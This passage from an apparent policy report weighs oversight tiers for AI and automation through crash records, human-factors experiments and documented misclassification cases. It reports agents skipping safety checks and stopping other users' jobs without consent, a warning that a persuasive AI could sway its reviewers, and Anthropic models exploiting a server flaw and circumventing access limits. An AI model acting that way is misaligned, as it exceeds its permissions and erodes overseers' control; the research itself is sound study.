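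In the formula from the theory of tiering, the fault was the car's failure to detect the truck, and the driver's supervision was supposed to keep q, the chance that a fault takes effect, close to zero. Supervision could do this only if the driver was looking at the road, realised that the car had not detected the truck, and acted in time. The records suggest that he was not looking at the road, but the investigators could not determine why. They found no sign of alcohol or other drugs and no evidence of phone use, though damage to the phone limited what they could learn from it.

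The NTSB's report on the crash cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation and at passive watching, a weakness that experiments on supervision examine directly. A system that drives well for half an hour also gives its driver little reason to expect a mistake in the next minute. The investigators gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. They found that Autopilot's design contributed because it let him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla had warned against.

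The car also relied on force on the steering wheel, which is a poor measure of attention because a driver can hold the wheel while looking at a screen. Tesla's check could therefore record compliance by a driver who wasn't supervising the car, much as a hospital's log could record approval by a doctor who signed thirty prescriptions without reading them. The NTSB asked manufacturers to find better ways to sense a driver's attention, and its report mentions cameras that track the driver's eyes or head.

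The car also let the driver turn on the steering feature on roads it was not meant for, including the one where he died. Tesla's manual said the feature was for highways with entry and exit ramps, where vehicles do not normally cross the traffic. The NTSB recommended that makers of Level 2 systems build in limits that confine them to the conditions they were designed for. California requires such limits at Levels 3 to 5 but not at Level 2, even though one might have prevented this death.

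Federal guidance had a similar gap. NHTSA's September 2016 policy gave detailed advice on vehicle performance for Levels 3 to 5, but none specifically for Level 2. NTSB argued that limits on operating conditions matter just as much for Level 2 systems, because they can handle fewer situations.

### Deaths without a mileage figure

Tesla shortened the warning times after the crash. Its new software also disabled the steering feature after three sets of warnings, for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. Crashes continued. NHTSA closed a long investigation of Autopilot in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. It set aside about half, for reasons such as missing data or another driver's fault. Of the remaining 467, 13 were fatal, killing 14 people. The agency concluded that Tesla's means of keeping drivers engaged were too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely. Tesla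 had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add more warnings and checks.

These counts show that supervision can fail repeatedly, but they can't be converted to a rate without mileage. Any rate would also need to be compared with one for similar roads, because Autopilot drivers use motorways heavily, and motorways have fewer deaths per mile than other roads with or without automation.

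In its 2017 report on the Florida crash, NTSB recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report the miles driven with their systems switched on. NHTSA still does not require this at any level, and warns that its crash counts are not adjusted for distance. Researchers can get some of the mileage for driverless fleets, because a few companies own the cars and publish totals. Level 2 systems are on millions of privately owned cars, and each manufacturer decides what to disclose.

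### Can the two records be compared?

The evidence does not establish that SAE levels rank risk backwards, with driverless taxis safer than supervised cars, partly because the reporting thresholds differ. Suppose a Level 2 fleet and a Level 4 fleet drive the same distance and each has 100 crashes. In each fleet, 10 crashes put someone in hospital, 15 end only in a tow, and 75 cause only property damage above $1,000. The Level 4 operator would report all 100, while the Level 2 manufacturer would report only the 10 that put someone in hospital. The Level 2 fleet's reported crash rate would be a tenth of the Level 4 fleet's, even though their actual crash records were the same.

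Manufacturers also miss some of the Level 2 crashes they should report. According to NHTSA, some cars record or transmit little data, so their makers may hear of a crash only if the owner contacts them. A manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed records can appear to have more crashes for that reason alone. Both problems make Level 2 look safer than it is, but the unknown mileage could make it look either safer or more dangerous.

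A comparison limited to deaths and serious injuries would avoid most of the threshold problem, since both groups must report those, but it would still have to account for differences in operating conditions. Driverless fleets operate in areas their companies choose, often on city streets at moderate speeds, with professional maintenance and staff who can help remotely. Owners use Level 2 on long motorway journeys, at speeds where a single mistake can kill. Driverless cars could therefore have fewer deaths per mile because of their operating conditions, their software or both.

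The strict rules may be one cause of the low crash rate. To carry the public in California, a company has to test its cars, argue that they are safe and keep them within approved conditions, and the state can shrink its fleet or ban it from driving in fog. Weak systems may never reach the road, while Level 2 systems face no such screening. If California abolished the permits because permitted cars rarely crash, crashes might increase.

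The level is also tied to capability. A company can sell a system that misses crossing trucks as Level 2, because the driver is supposed to notice them, but it could not responsibly run that system on the same roads without a driver. Level 4 cars therefore tend to have better sensors and software than Level 2 cars, and this can outweigh the loss of a human supervisor. Removing the driver from the 2016 Tesla would still have made it more dangerous on most roads, even though he did little on his last trip. More autonomy can therefore make any one car riskier even when more autonomous cars, as a group, have a lower crash rate.

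Regulators have good reason to check a Level 4 system closely before launch, since no driver will make up for its faults. They have less reason to assume that a lighter version of the same oversight is enough for Level 2, where the hazard is a driver who stops watching. A safety case for the software alone would not address that hazard. The remedies NTSB proposed, better monitoring of attention and limits on where the system can operate, address the car and driver together.

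Researchers could separate the effect of the rules from the safety of the cars by comparing how one company's software performs on similar roads in states with strict and lenient permits. They could also compare crash rates just before and after California restricts or enlarges a fleet. Such studies may become feasible for Levels 3 to 5 because California's new rules require companies to report mileage as well as collisions. Outside researchers can't do them for Level 2 because only the manufacturers have the mileage data.

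## What experiments show about advice, conversation and deployment

Light tiers for read-only and conversational systems are based on the assumption, also made in Level 2 driving, that a person will stop most mistakes before they do harm. Experiments can test this more directly than logs or incident records, because researchers decide which outputs are wrong and can measure the share that a person fails to stop. For a given task, that share estimates q, the chance that a fault takes effect.

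### Taking over from automation

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments from fields such as aviation and process control. Each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree rises when a machine does more of one function, or when it takes on later functions in the sequence from gathering information to carrying out an action. The analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment and measured how closely people's results followed the degree of automation, from −1 (exactly the reverse order) to +1 (exactly the same order):

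| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance. The other results fit a trade-off in which people perform better with more automation while it works, but worse once it fails. This supports heavier oversight of more autonomous systems, since their operators are less able to take over when the automation fails. The trade-off also means that keeping automation low makes people perform worse whenever nothing goes wrong.

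The trade-off looked sharpest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. The recovery figure is fragile because only two of the six experiments measured it. If it holds, a scheme based on interaction mode could miss the boundary, since a tool that flags a patient's abnormal test results and one that recommends a dose fall on opposite sides of it but are both read-only.

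Later researchers have disagreed about how far such findings apply outside the laboratory. Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experimental data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they think simple and complex systems differ in kind. They would rather derive design principles from observing complex work. *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) defended the trade-off and argued that changes to the model could answer some of the objections to its use in design. A newer experiment, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), is consistent with the meta-analysis. It used a simulated air traffic control task in which the automation sometimes failed to resolve a conflict between aircraft, and people with less automation resolved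 the missed conflicts faster.

### Following bad advice

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied whether people notice when a working machine is wrong, which is a different problem from taking over when one breaks. They used questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which shows whether people override their first intuition and think more carefully (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). Some participants worked alone, and others could consult a chatbot as often as they liked. The researchers made some of the chatbot's answers wrong.

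Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in an experiment with 359 people, those who opened the chat followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. The 79.8% figure overstates the harm from wrong advice, because many people would have answered incorrectly anyway. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people answered about 46% of questions correctly without the chatbot, 71% when it was right and about 31% when it was wrong. Wrong advice therefore reduced the number of correct answers by about a third. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident.

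The problem persists among experts. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025, in which physicians trained in AI received language-model advice that they could ignore. The advice was error-free for one group and included some erroneous recommendations for the other. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, reports that diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the error-free group and 14 percentage points lower in the other. Accuracy for the physicians' top choice of diagnosis was 18.3 points lower.

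The most reassuring result comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They could then change their answer after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against a guide, the public switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%.

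Those percentages appear to cover all the easier rounds with AI advice, but the advice was wrong in only about half of them, so the rates for wrong advice alone would be about 18% and 8%. Both are still far below 79.8%, perhaps partly because people in the aircraft experiment committed to an answer before they saw the advice. The experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate this effect.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military education and experience with AI helped them. The cadets were also better at identifying aircraft, with 77% accuracy in practice rounds against the public's 52%, so they had less need of advice. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, which makes the two groups harder to compare.

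If an autonomous system's q is 0.95, the choice of experiment changes the case for tiering by mode:

| Experiment | Share of wrong advice followed | How many times likelier an autonomous system's mistake is to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cadets identifying aircraft | About 8% | 12 |
| Public identifying aircraft | About 18% | 5 |
| Reasoning questions, after opening the chat | About 80% | 1.2 |

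The argument for putting advice in a light tier is strong in the first row and weak in the last.

The rate also depends on details that no tier form records. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. Participants corrected fewer errors when corrections took extra effort or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people missed more errors from a consistently accurate system than from one whose accuracy varied. An upgrade that makes errors rarer could therefore make people more likely to miss each one that remains.

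### Experts doing their own jobs

Many experiments use people with no stake in the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks (2025)* found nine studies that showed automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, and four that did not. All four gave experts a task that fitted their work. Among the nine that found the bias, the evidence was much weaker where experts did a realistic task. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check the AI's recommendations properly, especially online workers who earn more by finishing quickly.

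One well-known experiment is hard to explain this way. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. These specialists were reading the kind of image they read at work. But no patient depended on the result, and few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong in 30% of cases.

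A trial in real clinics found less influence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined whether physicians had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could hardly distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from those written without it, and the notes showed no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show how many of the chatbot's mistakes the physicians would have caught, because the comparison did not take into account whether its assessments were right.

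### Persuasion by conversation

The hazard with advice is that a person fails to notice a mistake. A system instructed to persuade can do harm without making a mistake, by changing what the person wants to do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on such persuasion with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a language model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

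Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message by the same model. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, conversation moved opinions 2.94 points, or 41%, further than the message did, which implies shifts of about 10 points from conversation and 7 from reading. With GPT-4.5, the advantage was 52%. A month after the conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

For this hazard, conversational systems do belong in a higher tier than read-only ones, although reading alone produced about two-thirds of the effect. But a single tier for "chatbots" would cover systems that differ in how persuasive they are. The model mattered about as much as the mode. Two versions of GPT-4o, similar in size but trained differently after the initial stage, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. Training, prompts and the choice of model can also work together. Hackenburg and colleagues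 estimated that the most persuasive combination would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of that combination's factual claims were inaccurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional persuaders and competitive debaters in 18,978 conversations. Ordinary online workers shifted opinions by 4.7 points and elite debaters by 8.3. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Coaching against the AI narrowed the gap but did not close it.

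When the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent at the speed of a human typist, it did no better than the coached debaters. It was the same model in the same chat window, and its advantage had come from how much information it could deliver. Limiting message length and speed could therefore reduce this hazard without changing the interaction mode, although it would also make an ordinary assistant less useful.

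Through conversation alone, AI also raised more than three times as much in real donations for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. A scheme that tiers oversight by interaction mode would reserve its top tier for systems that can make payments themselves, even though a system can also move money by persuading people to pay.

Persuasion is not always harmful, as when it leads someone to donate to a children's charity. The researchers had told these systems to persuade, whereas most companies do not tell a customer service chatbot to do so. The danger depends on who gives the instructions and why, so a system's purpose is a better guide to the danger than whether it holds conversations. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, and people at home may not sit through a dense political argument with a chatbot.

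The results raise a doubt about human approval as a safeguard. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system with the wrong objectives could influence the people who audit it. If an agent explains its proposed action in a chat, the approval step also gives it a chance to persuade the reviewer. These experiments did not test reviewers, so the size of that effect is unknown.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

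Conversation made much less difference in a trial of laboratory skills. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no protocols or help from staff.

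Four people with the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The models' clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with the models also tended to get further through each task. Both groups still named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because much laboratory work is easier to learn by watching.

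This is evidence for a low tier for those models, at least for this hazard. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so participants could get more help than ordinary users would have. But the result is less certain than the nearly equal completion rates suggest. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

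The result also reflects the models and users of its time. Most of the work used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. By June 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Mythos 5 as having reached its CB-1 threshold for help with known weapons. Four in ten participants who had access to the models never uploaded a photograph for the AI to examine, and people with more practice might get more out of the same system. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst case for frontier models.

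A scheme based on interaction mode would put a chat window from mid-2025 and one from late 2026 in the same tier. It would also assign a single tier to all of a model's hazards. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the models in the persuasion trials, and closely related models gave novices no significant advantage in the laboratory. A light tier could be about right for laboratory assistance and too light for persuasion.

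### One agent or a team

Deployment can change a system's behaviour even when the model and the task stay the same. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave a job either to one AI agent or to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a run used the same Claude model and shared a goal.

In one task, the agents built a tool to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a tool that caught at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient, but no tool could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the tool had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would be $1,445. The agents had to choose between safety and cost, and teams usually gave up more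 safety. In the other task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance getting views against limiting misinformation.

The table gives the difference in safety score between the team and the single agent, in percentage points. For the sepsis tool, the score is the share of cases it caught. For the recommender, it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis tool | News recommender |
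|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | About −1 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.1 | About −5 | −12 to −17 |

For Mythos Preview, a drop of 59 points means the team's tool missed about 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients with sepsis. The same model had the smallest gap on the recommender. Tests of a single agent would not have predicted either result, and a team's result on one task poorly predicted its result on the other.

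Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Team members were less likely than single agents to test the finished tool on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it if they did notice. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference shrank to about 4 points after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. This does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap, and the link was weaker for the recommender.

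An experiment with different team structures gives stronger support. When the manager made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole tool, with authority to change anyone's code, the average sepsis score rose by 26 points. Combining this role with a written safety specification worked most reliably. Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Oversight schemes whose upper tiers mainly add review may therefore not reliably improve safety, although all the reviewers here were AI agents and all the models came from Anthropic.

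### Separate agents for separate people

Agents can also get in each other's way when they work for different people. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single agent that served every user with an arrangement in which each user had their own. They ran 77 scenarios in four settings where people had to share something scarce. These are the results in three of them for Claude Opus 5, with separate agents that could exchange messages:

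| Shared resource | Measure | One agent for everyone | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for a software release | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The single agent honoured one user's request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule, about twice as often as the separate agents.

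When agents shared a computing budget, many in larger groups never acted. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, while Opus 5 agents never did. Personal assistants often placed an order before reading a message that would have changed it.

The best remedy therefore depended on the setting. Clearer instructions about urgent bookings raised the clinic agents' success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent. For the personal assistants, software that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages corrected 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs, while simply rerunning them corrected 46%. Putting one assistant in charge of placing the order hardly helped.

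A scheme based on interaction mode would put one agent, a team of nine and a clinic full of separate agents in the same tier, because all of them take actions. A capability threshold would not distinguish them either if they used the same model. An inventory of affordances might even rank them in the wrong order if reviewers assessed each agent alone. An agent that serves one patient needs less information than one that serves everybody, so it would look safer, but the group of single-patient agents did worse. Stanford's rule that every agent in a chain gets the chain's strictest category would change nothing where all the agents are already in the same category.

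These results don't justify putting every team in a higher tier. Sonnet 4.6 did almost as well on the sepsis task in a team as it did alone, and the right structure or instructions removed much of the gap elsewhere. Using a single agent for everyone also has risks that these experiments did not measure, such as exposing one user's information to another or repeating the same mistake for every user. A scheme could keep the tier but require a test of the whole arrangement when agents share work or a resource, and a new test when more agents join. Retesting matters because a clinic could approve one patient's agent and a month later find fifty others using the same calendar.

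### Rare harm, long use and real stakes

Experiments are too small to measure rare disasters. If a harm never occurs in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Srinivasan and colleagues typically ran each combination of model and team structure about 30 times, so an accident they never saw could still happen in as many as one run in ten. Even the 18,978 persuasion conversations could not rule out a harm that occurs once in about 6,300 conversations, which would mean more than 150 times a day in a service with a million daily conversations.

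Few experiments last long enough to show how habits form. The radiologists read 50 images, and the laboratory trial ran for eight weeks. Users of Anthropic's coding agent were still changing how they supervised it after hundreds of sessions, and dependence on a companion chatbot may take months to develop. Someone who checks every suggestion in a one-hour study might check very few after a year of good advice.

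Real stakes could change the results in either direction. A doctor with a patient in the room has more reason to be careful than a volunteer with a written case, but may also have less time. Researchers cannot ethically test this by letting bad advice injure people, but a hospital could occasionally insert a known error into an AI system's recommendations and have a pharmacist intercept any that a doctor accepts. After a few hundred such tests, the hospital could estimate q for its own staff and decide whether its advisory tools belong in a light tier.

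## Documented cases of misclassification

One well-documented case is enough to show that a read-only system can do serious harm. Documented cases cannot show how often this happens, however many there are, because they leave out uses that went well and failures that never became public, as the incident databases do. They are more useful for showing why a tier was wrong. A court file or a validation study often records what people believed a system did, what it actually did and who relied on it. Counts of incidents by level of autonomy leave out most of that detail.

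Few of the organisations involved had formally assigned a tier by interaction mode, so the tier given for each system is usually the one a mode-based scheme would have assigned. The interaction modes themselves are documented.

### A credit score that decided the loan

SCHUFA, a private German company, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay a debt. It compares each person with others who share certain characteristics and assumes they will behave alike. A lender turned down a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the company to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only sent information to its customers and that they made the decisions.

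The usual case for putting read-only systems in a light tier is much the same, and it failed in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's highest court. The dispute turned on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The court took the three conditions in turn:

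- The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court considered the word broad enough to include the result of a calculation.
- Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores by automated profiling.
- The German court that referred the case had found that lenders draw "strongly" on the score, and that a low one leads to a refusal in almost all cases. The effect on the applicant was therefore significant.

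Only the first of these points was difficult. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, it had been unclear whether a score could count as a decision, and the judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. They also had a practical reason for counting the score as a decision. If only the bank's refusal counted, the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would have made no decision to explain and the bank generally would not have the information.

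This kind of scoring is now unlawful unless an exception applies, such as a national law that authorises it or the person's explicit consent. The law must also protect the people scored, for example by letting them challenge the result. The CJEU did not find that OQ's score was wrong or itself measure how often lenders follow the scores. According to the law firm Michalsons, the CJEU sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption covers the scoring.

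In the four-factor formula, q is the chance that a faulty output takes effect uncorrected. If a low score leads to a refusal in almost all cases, q is close to 1, even though a bank formally makes each decision. SCHUFA's method is ordinary statistics and changes nothing in the bank's systems, so capability and affordances would also have suggested a light tier. Only the deployment context, lending to individuals, suggested a heavy one. The EU AI Act classifies systems by deployment context, and its Article 6(3) exemption does not apply to SCHUFA's scoring because scoring is profiling.

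However, the court's test is hard to turn into a tier because it depends on how heavily each bank relies on the score, which the company that calculates the score may not know.

### Warnings in a hospital and a school

Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. The model calculates a score from the patient's record and displays an alert if the score passes a threshold, but it does not order drugs or change records. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it before researchers outside the company published a large test of its accuracy.

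Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) ran that test in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They compared the model's scores with patient outcomes in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, using a threshold within Epic's recommended range.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Stays in which the patient developed sepsis | 2,552 (7%) |
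| Stays in which the score reached the alert threshold | 6,971 (18%) |
| Sepsis cases the model missed | 1,709 (67%) |
| Alerts that were followed by sepsis | 12% |
| Sepsis cases the model caught in which clinicians had not given antibiotics in time | 183 (7%) |

Staff would have had to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one who later developed sepsis. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported figures between 0.76 and 0.83. This measure is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, as Epic expects customers to do. In 2022, Epic overhauled the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it.

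The study covered one hospital system and measured predictions, so it does not show that any patient died because of the model. It does expose a weakness in human review. A doctor can reject a false alarm, and a hospital can count how often that happens, but when the model fails to warn, there is no alert to review. Reviewers would have had no alert for about two-thirds of the sepsis cases at Michigan. In such cases, the doctor may notice the infection anyway, or may take the lack of an alert as reassurance.

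A light tier was therefore a poor fit for this tool, and the deployment context alone could have shown that in advance. In 2022 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed software that detects sepsis and alerts clinicians as an example of a medical device.

However, context cannot distinguish a bad sepsis warning from a good one. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied a different tool, called TREWS, at five hospitals. Among patients whom it flagged before they had received antibiotics, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. The study was not randomised, and wards that respond quickly may also give better care in other ways. The two tools share a mode, a purpose and a setting, so a hospital would have to test their accuracy to learn which one to trust.

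In 2025, an AI weapons detection system at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the error as ordinary and attributes its severity to the procedure around it, including the lack of human confirmation before an armed response. According to the principal's letter to families, security staff had reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the principal had already passed it to the school's police officer. On either account, the system only issued an alert, and people's response to it led to an arrest at gunpoint. Human review offers little protection if a cancellation reaches responders later than the alert does.

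### A signature every 1.2 seconds

The insurer Cigna used a tool called PxDx that compares the diagnosis on a medical claim with a list of tests and treatments the company will pay for. If the two do not match, a company doctor can deny the claim. According to internal documents described in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that he and his colleagues signed denials in batches without opening patients' files.

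Cigna disputes the conclusion. It says PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not AI, and speeds up payment for routine claims. It also points out that the reviews happen after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care, although they can leave a patient with the bill.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that it had promised a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary but let an algorithm decide instead. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case continue. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling does not establish them.

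The speed of the reviews does not show that the denials were wrong either. If the list is accurate, a doctor could correctly reject a mismatched claim without reading the file. The documents do bear on q, because nobody can weigh a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. Any mistake in the list would therefore nearly always have taken effect unless the patient appealed. As in the fatal Autopilot crash, the safeguard checked for a gesture but could not detect whether anyone was paying attention.

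A scheme based on interaction mode would treat PxDx as a tool that advises a doctor. On the OECD's scale, it would have low autonomy because a person must agree to each denial. It has little capability and no obvious power to act on its own. The stakes would suggest a stricter tier, but even a scheme based on context could miss them if it relied on a list of uses. Annex III of the EU AI Act, as worded, covers risk assessment and pricing in health insurance but does not mention handling private insurance claims.

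California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a qualified health professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, and requires them to consider the patient's own history and circumstances. A signature alone would not meet that standard, but a regulator would need something like Cigna's timing records to find out whether a company was relying on signatures alone.

### Companion chatbots

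In 2024 a fourteen-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after several months of conversation with a chatbot persona on Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company and Google that October. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to go ahead, and in January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle her case and several others. The settlements do not establish whether the chatbot caused his death. In August 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old brought a similar case against OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, a general assistant not sold as a companion. OpenAI denies responsibility.

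Jiao and colleagues attribute the primary failure in the Florida case to overreliance or misleading human-like design. They list two contributing failures: the app did not direct a user who mentioned self-harm to crisis support, and it offered emotionally intimate characters to a minor. They also argue that checking replies one at a time could not have caught the problem, because a conversation can do harm even if no single reply breaks a rule.

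A conversational system would usually fall in a middle tier, with controls such as accuracy tests and a notice that the user is talking to a machine. Character.AI already displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up. A capability test would have found little, since the chatbot needed no unusual skill, and it had almost no affordances. The relevant context was the user's age, the months of use and the product's emotional purpose.

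Two US states have since regulated this kind of product. New York's law, which took effect on 5 November 2025, requires companies that offer AI companions to have a procedure for recognising and responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Companies must also remind users that they are not talking to a person, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues.

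California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires chatbot companies to have and publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and referring users at risk to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break and take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how they handle conversations about suicide. People harmed by a violation can sue.

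Both laws apply to systems designed to sustain a human-like relationship with the user, and California's explicitly excludes bots used only for customer service. They distinguish chatbots by purpose, which a single tier for all chatbots cannot do. The distinction is imperfect, because a homework assistant can become a confidant without its maker changing it, and a company that does not know a user's age does not have to apply the rules for minors.

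The Florida death is one of many incidents involving children. Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a minor or plausibly could have. Most came from a monitor run by the OECD. They assigned each incident one primary failure:

| Primary failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, organisation or context | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
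| Behaviour of the model | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

The first group includes 146 incidents of overreliance or misleading human-like design, of which 49 involved psychological harm. It also includes Snap's launch of a chatbot in an app with many young users. The chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to thirteen-year-olds, but might have drawn no complaints in a product for adults.

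These figures support tiering by deployment context rather than capability, but less strongly than the 59% suggests. The context group is broad and includes regulatory breaches as well as unsuitable settings. Two researchers coded the incidents independently, and their agreement on the primary failure was only moderate in a sample of 150 (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, where 1 is perfect), so Jiao and colleagues treat the results on failures as provisional. An incident can also have several causes, and a safer model might have prevented some of the incidents they attributed to context.

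The collection cannot show how common dependence on chatbots is either. It contains 316 incidents involving sexualised images of children and 79 involving addiction or compulsive use. But fake images circulating in a school soon bring in parents, police and reporters, while a child who talks to a chatbot for five hours a night may never be recorded as an incident. The missing cases are probably concentrated in the conversational mode, where the harm builds up slowly and in private.

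### What Anthropic's models could reach

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four groups of cases: Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used outside services to get around limits on its page-fetching tool. The company considers the real-world impact minimal.

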